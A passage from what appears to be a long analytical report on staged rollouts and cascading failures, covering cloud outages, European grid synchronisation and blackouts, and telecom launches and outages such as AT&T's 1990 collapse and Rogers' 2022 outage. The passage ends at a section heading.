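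Under some kinds of heavy load, the update made processes on a server wait for one another to release shared resources. Three things had raised the load. About 15 hours earlier, the chat and meeting service Teams had switched to these gateways from a separate set after a problem of its own. Nearly 14 percent of the gateways' capacity was out of service, which alone gave each remaining server 16 percent more work. American traffic was also at its daily peak. When some servers stopped responding, the system sent their traffic to others, which then stopped responding too. In less than two hours, more than 80 percent of the servers were unresponsive. If the rest had received all the traffic, each would have had more than five times its normal share.

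Three months of use by every user had not revealed this fault, so a smaller first step would not have either. Microsoft had run load tests, but only on older, weaker machines, and the problem was worse on newer ones with more processor cores. A test that put peak traffic, including Teams, on the newest machines might have found it. There was also some warning on the day, when isolated servers in some regions began to fail after Teams switched over.

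In Microsoft's global Outlook outage, restarted servers failed again as soon as they received traffic, as in a metastable overload. Spiker (2026), in *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage*, quotes Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna, who said rollback didn't help because the tools for quickly reversing a change could not undo one made several months earlier. Engineers had to write a new update that restored the old code, take groups of servers out of service to install it, and bring them back slowly. Microsoft Teams recovered sooner than the email service, Exchange Online, because only Teams could move to the other set of gateways, which Microsoft had built differently.

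### What was staged and what failed

| Case | What the operator released in steps | What reached everyone at once | Would a small first step have revealed the fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSB, 2018 | Cash machines, cards and other functions | Most customers' accounts | Only partly, since the platform also had to carry the full load |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | None of this update | A content file | Yes, within minutes |
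| Google Cloud, June 2025 | Program code | A quota policy | Yes, if the policy had gone to one region first |
| Azure Front Door, 29 October 2025 | Configuration data | Nothing, but the steps outran the crash | Yes, with a longer wait |
| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | Database permissions | A file built from the database | Yes, if a few servers had loaded the file first |
| Cloudflare, 5 December 2025 | A larger limit for the firewall | The switch that turned off a testing tool | Yes |
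| Cloudflare, February 2026 | Deletions, one after another with no check between them | Nothing | Yes, if the task had paused after the first few |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Copies of the new code | Orders with the reused flag | Only with a test on every server |
| Microsoft 365, 2026 | A gateway update | The extra load, months later | No |

A program's behavior depends on its data as well as its code, but operators are most careful with new code, because they expect it to contain mistakes. They treat changes to a policy, a list of bot features or an off switch as routine, and often want them to take effect everywhere at once. Google released its new quota check region by region, but this tested the new code only with old policies. The new code first ran with a new policy on 12 June, in every region within seconds. An operator has to stage both code and data so that each new combination runs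 in one region first.

Repairing a fault can also put a system into an untested state. The December outage at Cloudflare began this way, as did one at a Google data centre in London in October 2026 (Google Cloud, 2026). At the Google data centre, a routine test had revealed problems with the power supply, and staff disconnected one of the two main feeds for repairs. Six days after the test, an underground cable fault cut off the other feed. The controller that should have started the generators detected voltage on the disconnected line and treated it as a working supply. The backup controller ran the same logic and produced the same error, which made this a common-mode failure.

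The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, a newsletter on software engineering, argues that releasing configuration changes gradually makes little sense for smaller companies because gradual releases slow development. That is reasonable for a company whose worst outage would inconvenience a few thousand people, but the argument is weaker for Cloudflare or CrowdStrike, where one bad file can stop a large part of the internet or millions of computers.

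### The releases that leave no report

Like issue trackers, outage reports mostly leave out the faults that operators catch early. The Pragmatic Engineer similarly notes that the benefits of gradual configuration releases are visible only as an absence of incidents. Outage reports are therefore a poor guide to how often staging fails.

Suppose that companies make 1,000 faulty changes in a year, staging 900 of them and releasing 100 to everyone at once. If staging stops 95 percent of the faulty changes that go through it, 45 of them still cause outages, as do all 100 of the unstaged changes. The public sees 145 outage reports, 31 percent of them about staged rollouts. Staging fails once in 20 times in this example, but readers of the reports might conclude that it fails about a third of the time.

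The same bias makes all-at-once releases look more dangerous than they usually are. Cloudflare sent a new file of bot features to its whole network every five minutes, or about 105,000 times a year. Hardly any of those releases did noticeable harm, but in November 2025 files with the same kind of defect caused what Cloudflare called its worst outage since 2019. Staging can still be justified when failures are very rare if each one affects everyone, but the reports alone don't show how rare they are.

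Many large outages are unrelated to a release. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) includes drone strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Middle East, a cooling failure at another Amazon site, and the power failure in London.

The operators also write most of these reports, often within days, and their explanations can change. In its preliminary report, Microsoft attributed the missing gateway capacity to an unrelated issue from the previous day. In the final report, Microsoft (2026) attributes it to planned maintenance and describes the bug as a Windows defect specific to a configuration that Exchange Online used. Statements about what would have prevented an outage are even less certain, because nobody has tested them.

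Cloudflare has published one of the few figures on how many releases there are. In a single week in spring 2026, it started more than 50 deployments of the system that runs its customers' programs, but it did not say how many it had to stop.

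## Power grids: joining networks that must run in step

A software company can usually try a change on a few servers first. Engineers who join two power grids can prepare for years and watch closely afterwards, but the grids connect all at once, when somebody closes a switch. Grids also change gradually as people add solar panels and data centres, and together these additions have created dangers that no single one would have revealed.

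### One frequency for a continent

Public grids mostly use alternating current, in which the voltage rises and falls in a regular wave. In continental Europe the wave repeats 50 times a second, a frequency of 50 hertz (Hz). The large generators all turn in step, which engineers call synchronous operation. ENTSO-E's *Dispersed Generation Impact on CE Region Security* (2014), a study by the association of Europe's high-voltage grid operators, describes a single synchronous area from Portugal to Poland and from Denmark to Turkey. The frequency is the same throughout this area, apart from differences that last a few seconds at most.

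The frequency also shows whether supply matches demand. When a power station fails, the other generators have to deliver more power than their turbines supply, so they slow down and the frequency falls. When a large customer disconnects, the generators speed up and the frequency rises. According to SMARD, the German regulator's electricity data website, a change of more than 0.2 Hz makes protective devices disconnect networks and power plants.

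Before engineers close the switch between two grids, they have to match the frequency, the voltage and the phase, which is the point each wave has reached in its cycle. If both grids have voltage *V* and one wave is ahead of the other by an angle *δ*, the voltage across the open switch is 2*V* sin(*δ*/2). At 10 degrees this is 17 percent of *V*. At 180 degrees, when one wave peaks as the other bottoms out, the voltage is twice *V*, and closing the switch could send a destructive current through it. If one grid runs at 50 Hz and the other at 50.05 Hz, the angle completes a full cycle every 20 seconds and is within 10 degrees of zero for only about one of them.

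After the switch closes, the two grids have one frequency. If one side starts to run ahead, power flows to the other side, slowing the first and speeding up the second. Two grids either run in step or they don't, so engineers can't make 1 percent of a country's generators run in step with a neighbour while those generators are still in step with the rest of the country. They can send power between separate grids through converters, but converters don't make the generators on the two sides run in step.

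### The Baltic states, February 2025

Operators therefore do the work before and after the switch in stages. They simulate the joined grid and test generators and control equipment. The joining grid then disconnects from its old neighbours and runs alone, as an electrical island. Next, operators connect the two grids on a trial basis. During the trial, they can limit trade across the new lines and raise the limit as they gain confidence.

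Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania ran in step with the Russian-controlled grid until 2025. In conference slides, Kutjuns (2025) describes the move to the European grid as a project of almost 20 years. In July 2024, the three countries' operators gave notice that they would not extend their agreement with Russia and Belarus beyond 7 February 2025 (Council of the European Union, 2025). They disconnected at 9:09 a.m. on 8 February and ran as an island for 29 hours, testing their control of frequency and voltage without affecting customers.

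Running as an island is a harder test for local equipment than the connection that follows. At the moment of disconnection, the three countries were using 3,285 megawatts (MW), and their spinning machines stored 30,742 megawatt-seconds of energy. After a sudden loss of power *P*, the frequency begins to fall at 50*P* ÷ 2*E* hertz (Hz) a second, where *E* is the stored energy. If a 400 MW power station had failed, the frequency would have started to fall by about 0.33 Hz a second. Demand in the continental grid is roughly a hundred times larger, so if its stored energy is larger in proportion, its frequency would change about a hundred times more slowly after the same failure.

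In a large grid, distant groups of generators can speed up and slow down against one another. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* describes a well-known swing of this kind, which repeats about once every five seconds, between the eastern, central and western parts of the continental grid. An island test can't show whether new members will make such swings worse, because the island is disconnected from the rest of the grid. Engineers have to estimate the effect with models before the connection and measure it afterwards.

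The Baltic grids joined the continental grid at 2:05 p.m. on 9 February 2025 (ENTSO-E, 2025). The only connection ran through Poland. Operators monitored it as a trial until November, when they confirmed that the three countries met the technical requirements for staying permanently, according to *Continental European TSOs announce completion of synchronisation project*, from Lithuania's Ministry of Energy. If the trial had gone badly, the Baltic operators could have disconnected, but their agreement with Russia had lapsed, so their fallback was to run as an island, separate from other grids, as they had just done in a test.

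### Ukraine and Moldova, March 2022

Ukraine and Moldova were following a similar plan when war interrupted it. A 2017 agreement required them to certify their grid operators to European standards and modernise their control-room software and hardware, according to *Synchronisation of Ukraine's and Moldova's Grids with the European Electricity System*, from the Polish research institute PISM. The connection was originally planned for 2023, according to Swissgrid's *Emergency synchronisation of the power systems in Ukraine and Moldova* (2022).

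Ukraine's island test was due to run from 24 to 27 February 2022, according to CMS's *Ukrainian energy system joins unified European electricity system ENTSO-E*. It began a few hours before Russia invaded, and Ukraine's grid stayed isolated. Ukraine's grid operator asked for an emergency connection on 27 February, and Moldova's followed a day later. Ukraine could already exchange some power with the European grid, as New Power's *Ukraine’s electricity network stabilised by emergency synchronisation with European system* reports, but it could not rely on that grid to keep its own supply stable. On 16 March, the continental operators connected both countries for a trial.

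ENTSO-E's *Continental Europe successful synchronisation with Ukraine and Moldova power systems* (2022) attributes the speed of the connection to studies under way since 2017 and to extra safety measures. Ukraine skipped about a year of the planned preparation but still did the modelling and the island test. The test ended up lasting 20 days, during which Russian forces occupied the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant. Waiting had also become more dangerous, because an isolated grid under attack can't draw power from neighbouring grids when a power station fails.

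The connection held, but one success is weak evidence that the skipped work was unnecessary. Counting the Baltic attempt, there have been two successes in two attempts. By the formula for rare failures, that rules out only failure rates above about 78 percent.

### The eastern and western United States, 1967–1975

In *When the Grid Was the Grid*, the historian Julie Cohn describes a single synchronous grid that linked most of North America's power users from 1967 to 1975. Cohn regards building it as a great engineering achievement, but operating it was much harder, and the grid was unstable for a time. The eastern and western grids have run separately since 1975.

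A link between two grids can overload because its capacity may be small compared with the grids themselves. Suppose that lines that can carry 500 MW join two grids of equal size, each of which could handle the loss of a 1,000 MW power station alone. If such a station fails in one grid, generators in both respond equally, so half the missing power, 500 MW, flows across the link and uses its full capacity. If the link was already carrying power in that direction, it overloads, and protective devices split the grids apart.

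The problem gets worse with size because larger grids have more power stations. A failure of 1,000 MW happens somewhere more often, so a link of the same capacity also breaks more often. Testing either grid alone would not reveal this. However, operators could undo the connection even after eight years, because each grid could still run without the other.

### Germany's 50.2 hertz rule

In Germany, a problem developed gradually as households installed rooftop solar systems. Under requirements introduced in 2005 and 2006, generators on low-voltage lines had to switch off immediately if the frequency reached 50.2 Hz, according to Döring, a consultant at Ecofys. Such rules are meant to protect people when a neighbourhood loses its connection to the main grid, because local generators can keep its wires live. An unusual frequency is a sign that the connection has been lost.

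Solar power was negligible at the time, but by mid-2012 Germany had about 31 gigawatts (GW) of it, around 70 percent on low-voltage lines. Inverters, which convert a panel's direct current to alternating current, all measure the same frequency, so they would switch off together if it reached 50.2 Hz. This is called a common-mode failure. Döring puts the worst-case loss at about 14 GW, while the European grid can cope with a sudden loss of 3 GW.

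If the share of capacity at risk was always the same, the possible loss reached 3 GW when Germany had about 6.6 GW of solar power (31 × 3 ÷ 14), about a fifth of the 2012 figure. Nothing visible happened when the country passed that point, because each new panel worked just like the one before.

FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011), from a German technical body for electricity networks, counted about 315,000 systems that needed changing, with a total capacity of 9 GW. The systems averaged only 29 kilowatts each, so about 105,000 of them would have to run at full output to produce 3 GW. Testing one inverter would only have confirmed that it switched off when it should. DNV's *The German 50.2 Hz problem* presents the case as a reason to test the system as well as its components.

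The frequency in Germany reached 50.2 Hz during major disturbances in 2003 and 2006, when there was little solar power to lose. ENTSO-E later found that a more ordinary combination of conditions could also raise it to that level. At midday on 4 May 2012, the frequency was about 50.1 Hz in normal operation. A sudden loss of 2 GW of demand, such as when a cable exporting power to Britain fails, adds about 0.1 Hz more.

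ENTSO-E simulated this combination for a time of low demand and strong sun, assuming that Germany and Italy had finished the repairs they had planned by 2014. At 50.2 Hz, 6,253 MW of small generators switch off, and the surplus of power becomes a shortage. The frequency falls below 50 Hz, and other small generators switch off at their lower limits, including more than 5,000 MW at 49.5 Hz. At 49 Hz the grid starts cutting off customers automatically. If only 4,500 MW switches off at 50.2 Hz, the frequency levels out just above 49.7 Hz and no customers lose power. ENTSO-E therefore recommended 4,500 MW as the limit for the whole continental grid.

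Changing the rule for new inverters was quick, but retrofitting the old ones took years. Most needed a visit from a technician, and FNN expected 8,500 to 11,000 visits a month. Döring later counted 400,000 systems, which would take three to four years to retrofit at that pace. The German government's ordinance of July 2012 allowed less than two and a half years. In 2014, ENTSO-E expected the German and Italian programmes to finish by the end of 2015, or possibly a year later. By then Germany also had to deal with the opposite problem, plants that would switch off when the frequency fell too low. *Grid-related ancillary services*, from the German economics ministry (BMWi), reports that 27 GW of wind, biomass and other plants would switch off if the frequency fell to 49.5 Hz.

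One remedy for old inverters was to give them different switch-off frequencies, much as Google promised random waits after many of its programs restarted together. Newer inverters reduce their output gradually as the frequency rises, so thousands of them acting together now help to steady the grid. This gradual reduction has been mandatory across Europe since 2018, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Solar power poses no risk to German grid stability*.

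### Data centres in Virginia

Large customers can also disconnect together. NERC, which writes reliability standards for North American grids, describes a case from the evening of 10 July 2024 in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. A lightning arrester failed on a power line in Virginia and caused a short circuit. Equipment at each end of the line switched it off, then tried three times to switch it back on in case the fault had cleared. The two ends made most of these attempts at different times, so the area had six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each one cut the voltage to between 25 and 40 percent of normal for less than a tenth of a second.

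Data centres have batteries to carry them through such dips, and many return to the grid almost at once. But some switched to backup power after three dips within a minute and stayed on it until somebody reconnected them by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 MW of demand left the grid at that moment and did not return for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 MW, all from data centres.

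Each rule made sense on its own, but the grid's operators had not anticipated how the two would interact. If the line's equipment had waited more than a minute between attempts, no one-minute period would have contained three dips, but the utility controlled the line and its customers controlled the counting.

The loss did little harm. The frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 Hz, and operators brought the voltage down from 7 percent above normal. Power Magazine points out that the data centres kept running, so their own records would show no problem.

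Gradual growth did reveal this fault while it was still fairly small, but the repair was too slow. PJM, the region's grid operator, reports another loss of about 1,500 MW in February 2025, and one of about 3,800 MW, nearly 4 percent of its total demand, on 22 July 2026. The 2026 loss came in two waves. According to the local utility's preliminary figures, 2,970 MW disconnected after a single line failed. This loss of demand raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. Together, these are slightly more than the loss PJM reports.

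Six days earlier, the US energy regulator had ordered NERC to write enforceable standards for data centres and similar customers. PJM does not expect rules on how large a disturbance these customers must tolerate until 2027.

### The Iberian blackout, April 2025

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power, leaving more than 50 million people without electricity, some in Spain for up to 16 hours. ENTSO-E (2026) concludes in its final report that many factors combined to cause the blackout. It was the first blackout in Europe in which rising voltage made generators disconnect in a cascade.

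Unlike frequency, voltage differs from place to place. Operators control it partly through reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment without doing useful work. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Long lines supply more than they absorb when they carry little current, so a lightly loaded grid tends to have a high voltage.

Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output. For example, a plant that generated 100 MW and absorbed 20 units would absorb only 10 after reducing its output to 50 MW, even if the voltage was already too high. The effect of one plant is small, but soon after 12:32, large renewable plants together reduced their output by about 500 MW, and the voltage rose at many places in Spain.

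At 12:32:57, high voltage caused a transformer near Granada to disconnect, cutting off 355 MW of generation. Nineteen seconds later, another 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz, followed within two seconds by 928 MW in several other areas. Each loss removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further. By 12:33:19, Spain and Portugal were falling out of step with the rest of Europe.

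Operators' earlier fixes had made this more likely. In the previous half hour, the grid had twice begun to swing, and operators had calmed it by reducing exports and reconnecting lines. Both steps left lines more lightly loaded and raised the voltage. While the voltage was low during the swings, operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a set of slides on the findings, shows that only about 58 percent of the reactors' capacity was in use at 12:32. Staff had to connect the rest by hand and ran out of time.

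Spain also allowed up to 435 kilovolts on this part of the network, while most of Europe keeps it below 420. Spanish generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age. This left at most 5 kilovolts between the highest permitted voltage and mass disconnection, and no margin for some generators.

### What monitoring and models had missed

Operators had almost no live measurements from solar systems smaller than 1 MW, so the investigators had to use data from two inverter manufacturers. The data showed rooftop systems disconnecting as the voltage rose. Many larger plants had the wrong protection settings. Some disconnected at a lower voltage than the rules allowed, or without the delay that would have let a brief peak pass. In a model that assumed everybody followed the rules, these plants would have stayed connected.

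The speed of the collapse was another problem. It took less than 90 seconds, while the tools operators use to check a grid's security typically run every 5 or 10 minutes, or when an event triggers them, according to EPRI, an American research institute for the power industry. Such checks might still have helped earlier in the day, because fewer of the power stations that control voltage were scheduled that day than on any earlier day of 2025.

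The official criteria for grid incidents were also a poor guide to danger. High voltage counts only if it lasts more than 30 seconds, according to an extract from the final report in gruizlegal's *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026). In Spain, the voltage was more than 10 percent above normal for only 16 seconds before the grid collapsed. The earlier swings did not meet any of the criteria either. A similar cascade that stopped before the grid collapsed might not have counted as a voltage incident.

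Some causes remain unknown. The investigators, quoted in WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025’* (2026), explained that owners of some plants had no fault records and that inaccurate clocks made it hard to put events in order. According to Digital Substation, there were also too few high-speed instruments to reconstruct the swings fully.

The automatic defences worked as designed but could not stop the collapse. Their designers had mainly prepared for a shortage of generation, in which the frequency falls and the grid cuts off customers to restore the balance. Cutting off customers does not lower the voltage, and can raise it because the lines then carry less power.

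The investigators recommend automatically controlling the reactors and renewable plants that respond to the voltage. They also want operators to investigate every unexpected disconnection in normal operation, even harmless ones. This could expose wrong settings one plant at a time, before many plants face the same high voltage together. A 2024 incident in southeastern Europe had given a larger warning, with remarkably similar root causes, according to Power Magazine.

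### Simulating what nobody can try

Engineers can simulate failures that no operator would cause on a real grid, such as switching off 14 GW of solar panels on a sunny day. ENTSO-E's *System Defence Plan* (2022) tests the automatic defences of the continental grid against sudden imbalances of up to 44 GW, nearly 15 times the loss that the grid must handle routinely. Simulation can also find a limit before the grid passes it. Watching solar power grow would not have revealed the 4,500 MW limit, because nothing happens at that level until there is a disturbance.

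Engineers can check part of a model against ordinary events. On 4 July 2012, the grid lost 2 GW of demand and its frequency changed by at most 0.08 Hz, in line with ENTSO-E's simulations. But such an event reveals little about small generators, because the frequency doesn't reach the point at which they switch off. The model depends on a list of their settings, which was incomplete. The 2014 update added small hydroelectric, thermal and other plants to a study that had covered only wind and solar power.

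A model also has to include the right quantities. The 2022 study tracks one average frequency for the entire continental grid. That is enough to model a sudden shortage of generation, but a model without local voltages could not have predicted the Iberian cascade, however good its data.

After the blackout, the investigators simulated the voltages and found that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. They also found that more inertia, the stored energy of spinning machines, would not have kept Spain and Portugal in step with the rest of Europe. The simulation was useful because nobody could compare the two remedies on the real grid, but the investigators ran it when they already knew about many of the plants that had disconnected too early. To make such predictions possible before a blackout, they recommend that operators check the actual protection settings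 and share detailed models across the continent, though these recommendations are voluntary.

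## Telephone and mobile networks: launches, cutovers and upgrades

A new mobile network can start with perhaps a dozen phones, unlike a connection between two power grids, which can't start so small. The operator usually begins in a laboratory, where engineers check that the radio equipment, routers and customer database work together. Next, staff carry phones around the first areas with coverage and look for places where calls drop. The operator then invites some customers to use the network, often for free. They bring untested phones and use them in unexpected ways. The operator may then open one region before offering the service to everyone.

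An old telephone exchange is harder to replace in steps. In a traditional landline network, a pair of wires connects each home to one exchange, and the rest of the network sends all calls for a block of numbers to that exchange. Two exchanges can't serve the same pair of wires, because both would respond when the customer picked up the phone. If engineers moved a tenth of the lines each week, the block of numbers would be split between two exchanges for more than two months, and every incoming call would need an extra step to find the right exchange.

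To replace a telephone exchange, engineers install the new one alongside the old one, wire the lines to it in advance, make test calls, and then switch all the lines within minutes, usually at night. They can switch the lines back if they keep the old exchange for a while. The new exchange gets its first full load the next morning. Networks that look up each number in a database can move customers one at a time, but the operator then has to run both sets of equipment for longer.

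### Rakuten Mobile, 2019–2020

Rakuten, a Japanese online retailer, built a mobile network that ran almost entirely as software on general-purpose servers, and planned to open it in October 2019. According to Fierce Wireless, the company fell behind in finding sites for its base stations (the radio equipment that phones connect to) and linking them to optical fibre. It instead announced a free trial for 5,000 subscribers that would grow in waves (Rakuten Mobile, 2019). It admitted up to 20,000 more in a second wave in January 2020 (Rakuten Mobile, 2020) and set the full opening for 8 April.

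The trial exposed at least one serious fault. In November 2019 the company said that its network had full redundancy, meaning a spare for every essential part. A fault then interrupted calls and data for the original 5,000 users, according to a Japan Times report cited by the SAMENA Council, a telecom industry group. A fault that cuts off every user is as easy to notice with 5,000 users as with 5 million, but it affects a thousandth as many people.

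The trial was less informative about heavy traffic. Fierce Wireless quotes a government count of 532 base stations, so the first wave averaged about nine users per station. For the full opening, Rakuten Mobile (2020) offered a free first year to 3 million subscribers, 120 times the number of people in both trial waves combined.

The jump was smaller in practice, because people sign up over months and Rakuten did not have to carry all their traffic. Outside Rakuten's own coverage, customers used the network of a rival, KDDI, with a limit of 2 gigabytes a month at full speed, according to Analysys Mason's *All eyes are on Rakuten Mobile's MNO launch* (2020). This let Rakuten launch before it had built a national network but also exposed its customers to KDDI's network failures, including a large one in 2022.

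### Reliance Jio, 2016

Reliance Jio ran a far larger trial in India. The national regulator, TRAI, reported in its *Authority's Response to Department of Telecommunications' Reference dated 5th April, 2017* (2017) that Jio had about 6.21 million subscribers when it opened across the country on 5 September 2016. Most people these subscribers wanted to call were customers of other operators. Calls between operators pass through points of interconnection, where two networks meet, and each point can carry only a limited number of calls at once. TRAI's rules allow congestion at these points to block at most 0.5 percent of calls, averaged over a month.

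Business Standard's *Jio tussle* reports figures that Jio published for 22 September. Of 61.3 million attempts to call Airtel customers, 78.4 percent failed. So did 84.1 percent of attempts to call Vodafone customers and 33.6 million of the 43.9 million attempts to call Idea customers. Across the three networks, about 80 percent of 152 million attempts failed.

TRAI asked the rival operators for their data too. TRAI's *Direction to TSPs dated 07.10.2016* (2016) describes the failure rate in the busiest hour as "exorbitantly high" in many service areas, without giving a number. An unnamed senior TRAI official put it at 80 to 90 percent in some areas, according to The Wire's *Reliance Jio Call Failures*. A single day with 15 percent failures would use up the 0.5 percent allowance for a 30-day month (15 ÷ 30 = 0.5).

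Failures rise steeply once demand outgrows a link. An E1, a standard link of the kind these operators used, typically carries 30 calls at a time. By the usual formula for calls that arrive at random, it meets the 0.5 percent limit if customers want an average of 19 calls at once. At twice that demand, about 27 percent of call attempts fail, and at four times, about 61 percent fail.

Redialling also makes the figures look worse. If each attempt has a 78.4 percent chance of failing and callers give up after four attempts, about 62 percent of callers eventually get through, and the average caller makes nearly three attempts. Most Jio callers may therefore have eventually reached the person they wanted, though the figures are hardly compatible with good service.

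The trial had revealed this problem well before the launch. Jio asked its rivals for more capacity on 21 June, and on 14 July it complained to TRAI that congestion was already causing calls to fail. It had also told its rivals that it expected over 100 million subscribers in its first year. The operators disputed who was responsible for preventing the failures.

TRAI blamed Jio's rivals, arguing that the duty to connect calls was absolute and that Jio could not finish testing without enough links. It also noted that Airtel sometimes supplied capacity within two or three days once under pressure, and concluded that Airtel had delayed on purpose to hold back a competitor. In October 2016, TRAI recommended a penalty of 500 million rupees for each affected service area. The Wire counts 21 areas for Vodafone, 21 for Airtel and 19 for Idea, which brings the total to 30.5 billion rupees. The government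 demanded the money in 2021, but a tribunal suspended the collection.

The rivals replied that Jio was giving millions of people free service and calling it a test. Airtel said that almost 90 percent of the traffic between the two networks came from Jio's side. The rivals also considered the fee of 14 paise a minute for completing these calls too low to cover their costs. They pointed to a rule that gave them 90 days to add capacity after payment. Jio opened 76 days after its request of 21 June.

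India's telecommunications department sympathized with this view. It said that operators normally need only a few links during a test, to check that calls go through, and that Jio should not have opened before it had enough links or had settled the dispute. Three members of the country's competition authority saw grounds to investigate the rivals for collusion, while two thought Jio "was more to be blamed", as Sikri (2018) records in the Supreme Court judgment *Competition Commission of India versus Bharti Airtel Limited and Others*. The two dissenters noted that by 8 November, two of the three rivals had supplied many more links than Jio had asked for.

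The quick deliveries are good evidence that the rivals could have acted sooner. But Jio knew about the congestion and chose the date. It could have limited new sign-ups until the links caught up, which would have spared its customers most of the failed calls. Its rivals, though, could then have kept it small for as long as they liked by supplying links slowly. Waiting for each step to succeed is a weaker safeguard when competitors control whether a step succeeds.

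### AT&T, 15 January 1990

Jio's problem was visible during its trial, but AT&T's long-distance network in the United States ran for weeks with an unnoticed fault. The network began to fail on the afternoon of 15 January 1990 and took nine hours to stabilise. *All Circuits are Busy Now*, an account of the collapse, reports that over 50 million calls were blocked.

The network had 114 large switches, computers that route calls between cities. AT&T had put new software on all of them in mid-December, according to Larry Seese, its director of technology development. *Cause of AT&T network failure* (Neumann, 1990) relays his explanation from the magazine *Telephony*. *All Circuits are Busy Now* dates the upgrade to early December and says AT&T had tested the code rigorously.

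The trouble started when a piece of equipment at the New York switch developed a fault it couldn't correct. The switch reset the equipment, which takes four to six seconds, and signaled the switches linked to it not to send new calls in the meantime. The reset worked, and the switch began handling calls again.

Under the old software, a recovered switch signalled that it was working, and its neighbours checked. The new software saved time by leaving out this signal. The recovered switch started sending calls, and when a neighbour received the first call message, it updated its records to show that the switch was back. If a second call message arrived during that update, the neighbour's software tried to carry out a meaningless instruction. The neighbour then shut down to avoid spreading the problem, and signalled to the switches linked to it that it was out of service. When it had reset,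 it started sending calls too, and these could bring down its own neighbours in the same way.

A message that Wolfe (1990) forwarded in *problems/risks due to programming language* traces the fault to one misplaced "break" command in C code. This command exits the nearest enclosing loop or "switch" block (a list of alternative cases, unrelated to telephone switches). The programmer had put it inside an "if" clause, intending to exit only that clause, but the program exited the whole block.

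The fault was harmless until a switch recovered and two of its call messages reached a neighbour very close together. Suppose, for illustration, that the neighbour needs a hundredth of a second to update its records. If messages from the recovered switch arrive ten seconds apart on average, the chance that a second one arrives during the update is 0.1 percent. If the switch is working through a backlog of calls and sends ten messages a second, the chance is about 9.5 percent.

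The number of neighbours also matters. If every switch is linked to the other 113, one recovery brings down an average of 0.1 neighbours in the first case and about 11 in the second. The chain tends to grow when this average is above 1, so a fault that could pass unnoticed on a quiet day could spread across the country on a busy one. The chain also continued long after New York's original fault had gone, like the self-sustaining overloads of computer services. AT&T ended it by reducing the number of messages in the signalling network, which gave switches time to finish resetting.

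If AT&T had first put the software on ten switches, and only those ten could fail in this way, one recovery with the backlog would have brought down an average of 0.86 of the other nine. The chain would usually have stopped after a few switches, and the 104 switches without the software would have kept working. A partial rollout would therefore have prevented the national collapse for as long as the software stayed on only those ten switches.

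Running the new software on ten switches first might not have revealed the fault, though. With all 114 switches running it, about a month passed before one recovered at a moment that triggered the fault. If the trigger had to come from one of the ten, it would have taken nearly a year on average. Deliberately resetting a switch under a heavy load of test calls would have been a much faster way to look for the fault. Neumann noted that, after the collapse, the fault could be reproduced in a test network.

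### Rogers, 8 July 2022

AT&T installed one change on every switch. The Canadian operator Rogers divided an upgrade into seven phases. The first five went well, but the sixth cut off more than 12 million customers. The outage lasted about 26 hours, with service returning gradually.

Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability Following the 8 July 2022 Outage* (2024), an independent review published by the Canadian regulator, the CRTC, describes how the outage began. Rogers's mobile and landline services shared one core network, whose routers direct data to its destination. Distribution routers connect this core to the parts of the network that serve customers, and they send the core routers information about which destinations they can reach. A filter limited how much of this information they sent. At 4:43 a.m., staff deleted the filter while tidying up the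 configuration. Routing information then flooded the core routers, which had no limit on how much they would accept, and they began to fail within two minutes.

Rogers could not quickly undo the change. Its engineers' remote access and most of their phones depended on the core network that had failed. Staff had to travel to the equipment, and Rogers sent them SIM cards from other operators so that they could talk to one another. The engineers had made several changes that night and at first focused on the wrong routers. They took about 14 hours to find the cause.

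The outage also affected emergency calls. Rogers's radio masts were still working, so many phones stayed connected to them and did not look for another operator's network when the user dialled 911. If the masts had failed completely, more people might have been able to call for help.

Rogers initially rated the upgrade as high-risk. Its procedure took earlier successes into account, so the rating fell to medium and then, for the sixth phase, to low. A low rating meant staff didn't need a laboratory test, extra checks or approval from more senior managers. Xona Partners considers this contrary to normal industry practice, which is to treat such a routing change as high-risk regardless of how earlier phases went.

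### What five successful phases are worth

Even if all the phases had been alike, five successes would rule out only failure rates above about 45 percent, by the formula for rare failures.

The phases differed. If an earlier one had removed the same filter under the same conditions, the core would have crashed then. Earlier successes are some evidence about what the phases have in common, such as the team's competence, the quality of the overall plan and the tools for installing changes, but they are very little evidence about a danger that first arises in phase six.

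Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the shared plan has a flaw, which would give each phase a 50 percent chance of failing, and a 5 percent chance that phase six fails for an unrelated reason. Before the upgrade starts, the total risk in phase six is just under 10 percent. After five successful phases, the chance of a flaw in the shared plan is only about 0.3 percent, and the risk in phase six is a little over 5 percent. Even a hundred successful phases would not bring it below 5 percent. This evidence would justify cutting the rating somewhat, but not skipping the test of the one thing that was new.

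The rating should also depend on how much harm a failure would do. Five successes had not reduced that harm, because the core still carried every service for every customer. If phase six has a 5 percent risk of failure, a laboratory test that costs 100,000 dollars and would catch half of the failures pays for itself when an outage would cost more than 4 million dollars.

In a staged rollout, the operator makes the same change in more and more places, so each success is direct evidence about the next step. Rogers could perhaps have removed the filter from a single distribution router first. But one router might have been enough to flood the core, much as one upgraded node stopped a whole Cassandra cluster. Overload protection, which limits how much information the core routers accept, would have prevented the flooding.

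Rogers has since added such overload protection and begun separating its mobile and landline cores. Its new method of rating risk would have rated the 8 July change as high risk. Xona Partners thinks the method is better but too complex to judge until it has been used. The CRTC's *Telecom* (2024), a letter to the company, says that Rogers has addressed the cause of the outage and has confirmed that it carried out all the recommendations.

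### KDDI, July 2022, and the rush to reconnect

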